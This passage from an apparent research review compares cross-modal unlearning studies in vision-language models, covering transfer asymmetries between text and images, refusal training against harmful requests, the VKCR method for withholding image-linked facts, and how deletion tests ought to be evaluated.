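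| Method | Unlearned from text, tested on text | Unlearned from text, tested on images | Unlearned from images, tested on images | Unlearned from images, tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 30.0 / 19.1 | 8.4 / 17.0 | 30.2 / 19.3 | 18.3 / 17.3 |
| DPO | 26.2 / 10.7 | 6.8 / 7.9 | 26.6 / 10.0 | 16.7 / 8.5 |
| NPO | 35.3 / 14.9 | 11.6 / 11.9 | 37.4 / 14.7 | 22.2 / 12.5 |
| Refusal training | 32.2 / 12.2 | 10.0 / 9.1 | 33.8 / 10.9 | 20.8 / 9.9 |

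About 60 percent of the effect of unlearning from images carried over to text questions, while only 26 to 33 percent of the effect of unlearning from text carried over to image questions. Liu and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and again when they used LoRA on the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

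The second number in each pair makes the asymmetry look even larger. After the model unlearned from text, its accuracy on image questions fell about as much for the subjects it was supposed to remember as for the targets, so most of the drop may have been general damage. With LoRA, the targets lost at most about 3 points more than the other subjects. When the model unlearned from images, its accuracy on text questions fell 8 to 11 points more for the targets than for the other subjects with every method except gradient ascent. The comparison is imperfect because the other subjects are related to the targets and could lose some accuracy for that reason.

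After unlearning from text with all weights updated, the model no longer gave Taylor Swift's birthplace when the question contained her name. With three of the four methods, it still named West Reading or nearby Reading when given her photo.

The asymmetry may arise because the text passages contain the target's name. Training can make those passages less likely by changing how the model processes the name, which wouldn't affect a question that identifies the target only by a photo. The image passages don't contain the name, so training has to change either how the model processes the photo or later processing that text questions may also use. Nobody has tested this explanation, which could be done by tracing which weights each kind of unlearning changes.

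These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment on invented people. Qwen3-VL probably learned most facts about birthplaces and film directors from text. If removal through the original modality always affected both routes equally, unlearning from text should have worked well on photos. But Gemma had just learned only one link for each invented person, from their looks to a name. UNLINK-VL tests facts about a subject that the model must first recognise, and the model may have been trained on those facts many times in both modalities.

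### When unlearning means learning to refuse

A second study of cross-modal forgetting found the opposite asymmetry. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tried to stop three VLMs from answering harmful requests. All three use language models from the LLaMA family but connect images to them differently. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small projector, InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS has gated cross-attention layers like Flamingo's.

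The researchers used gradient ascent on harmful answers and trained the model to refuse the same requests. A third training term kept its behaviour on ordinary inputs close to the original. In the main tests, they changed only the language model, then used an automatic safety classifier to measure how many answers were still harmful.

After training on text, all three models gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5 percent of the harmful requests in images. Transfer from images to text was weaker:

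| Model | Harmful answers to text before training on images | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| IDEFICS | 31.9% | 9.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 15.3% | 2.8% |

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to how each model combines images and text. That is possible, but the test has only 72 questions, so the three final scores correspond to 10, 7 and 2 harmful answers. The models also use different image encoders and started from different rates of harmful answers.

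The classifier probably overstates how well the training worked. Three people judged a sample of the answers without knowing which model had produced them, and the classifier missed about half of the answers they considered unsafe. It missed 74 percent of such answers from models that had undergone unlearning.

Balaji and colleagues also tried training only the image encoder or only the layers that connect it to the language model. Neither affected the model's responses to text requests. They conclude that the harmful behaviour is located in the language model, but text requests don't use the other parts, so training those parts couldn't have affected the responses wherever the behaviour was located.

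Their proposed improvement, CrossInf, uses a few examples from the other modality to estimate which parts of the language model affect both, then trains only those parts. After this training, the classifier judged LLaVA's answers harmful for 1.4 percent of the text questions and found no harmful answers from the other two models. CrossInf doesn't train on the examples from the other modality, but a developer still needs some data from both modalities to choose the parts. LLaVA's rate of explicit refusals didn't improve, and many of its other answers were repetitive or incoherent.

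The two studies measure different things, which can explain much of their disagreement. A model can refuse many different requests once it recognises them as harmful, whereas forgetting where one singer was born requires a change that affects only that fact. Training on text could therefore teach a general refusal that also works for images without erasing anything the model knows.

The kind of image also matters. To test transfer from text to images, Balaji and colleagues used pictures of written text. Reading such a picture may put a VLM in a state close to the one that typed words produce. The photos in UNLINK-VL show a face or a building that the model has to recognise, which is a much harder way to reach the same fact.

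The tests in the two directions were also not equivalent. For images to text, Balaji and colleagues trained on one dataset and wrote their own text questions on the same topics, with varied wording, so some failures may come from the change in wording. UNLINK-VL uses the same facts in both directions, so it gives stronger evidence about which direction works better for facts. Differences in model architecture could also contribute, since neither study ran both kinds of test on the same model.

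Training LLaVA on text reduced the share of image requests it didn't refuse from 86 percent to 1 percent. Yet its internal representations of those images hardly changed, with a CKA similarity of 0.95 between the versions before and after training. The model seems to have learned to respond differently to much the same internal state, which looks more like blocking knowledge than erasing it. Both studies also found that knowledge that seemed gone could resurface when the input changed.

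### Withholding a fact from one image

Sometimes the purpose is to block one route and leave the others open. For instance, a person's biography may be public, but a stranger shouldn't be able to retrieve it with only a photo of that person. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called VKCR. It is meant to stop a model from giving protected information when given a particular image, while letting it use the same information to answer permitted text questions.

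VKCR compares the model's internal states when the model gives the protected information with its states when it describes harmless parts of the same image. The simpler of its two versions limits weight changes to directions that separate these two sets of states. Training then makes the protected answer less likely and favours a harmless description. It also penalises false answers the model starts to give instead.

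A model can appear to forget a fact by inventing another. On one set of mostly fictitious profiles, an older method reduced a score for leaked information in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's written reasoning from 50 percent to 21, but raised the score for unsupported claims from 36 to 57. VKCR reduced the leakage score to 7 and the unsupported-claims score to 18.

Li and colleagues tested whether the change was specific to the protected image (the "on-key" image) by replacing it with a different image or a blank one (the "off-key" controls).

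| Image shown | Leakage before VKCR | Leakage after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected image (on-key) | 50.3% | 7.4% | 85.3% |
| Different image (off-key) | 22.5% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Blank image (off-key) | 15.5% | 13.2% | 15.0% |

Most of the effect depends on the protected image. Some leakage also occurs with a blank image, so it does not depend on recognising the picture. The model may be guessing some details from the question or from profiles it has seen.

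After VKCR, leakage was 7 percent with the protected image and 13 to 16 percent with a blank one. If the method had only removed what the image contributed, leakage with the protected image should have fallen to about the blank-image level. The lower figure suggests that the model learned to avoid the information when given the protected image, although the difference could also come from the examples of harmless descriptions used in training.

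The controls don't test access by name, but Li and colleagues also asked about the same information in text-only questions and report that it remained largely available. This result is consistent with a single entry whose image route is blocked, or with separate entries for images and text. The models had ample opportunity to form separate entries, because the researchers first trained them on the full dataset, which contains both image and text examples. Li and colleagues describe their claim as behavioural and don't claim to have erased a particular internal pathway.

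The separation was less complete in LLaVA-1.5-7B on another set of profiles. VKCR reduced leakage from 99 to 35 percent, but the score for answers about profiles the model was supposed to keep fell from 69 to 59. The researchers suggest that the same layers support many identities and facts, so changing one association can disturb neighbouring ones.

### What a deletion test has to cover

A request to delete information often identifies a person by name, but a later user may have only a photo. On UNLINK-VL, unlearning the facts from text with NPO lowers accuracy on text questions from 85 to 50 percent, but the model still answers 71 percent of questions with a photo correctly. A test that used only names would miss most of the remaining access.

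Corrections need the same check. After editing with FiNE, InstructBLIP gave the new answer to 86 percent of questions with an image, but to only about two-thirds of text-only questions. Tests of models that generate images have to include image generation, since an edit that changes what a model writes often doesn't change what it draws. Aerni and colleagues also found that a model with safety training only in text could still produce unsafe images.

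A useful evaluation would test each fact in every modality the model accepts or produces, before and after the change, and include facts that should stay the same. The earlier results show whether the model could recognise the person in a photo to begin with, and the facts that should stay the same reveal general damage that could otherwise be mistaken for successful deletion. Even a model that passes in every modality may still have the information in its weights, which matters most when the developer releases those weights and other people can train the model further.
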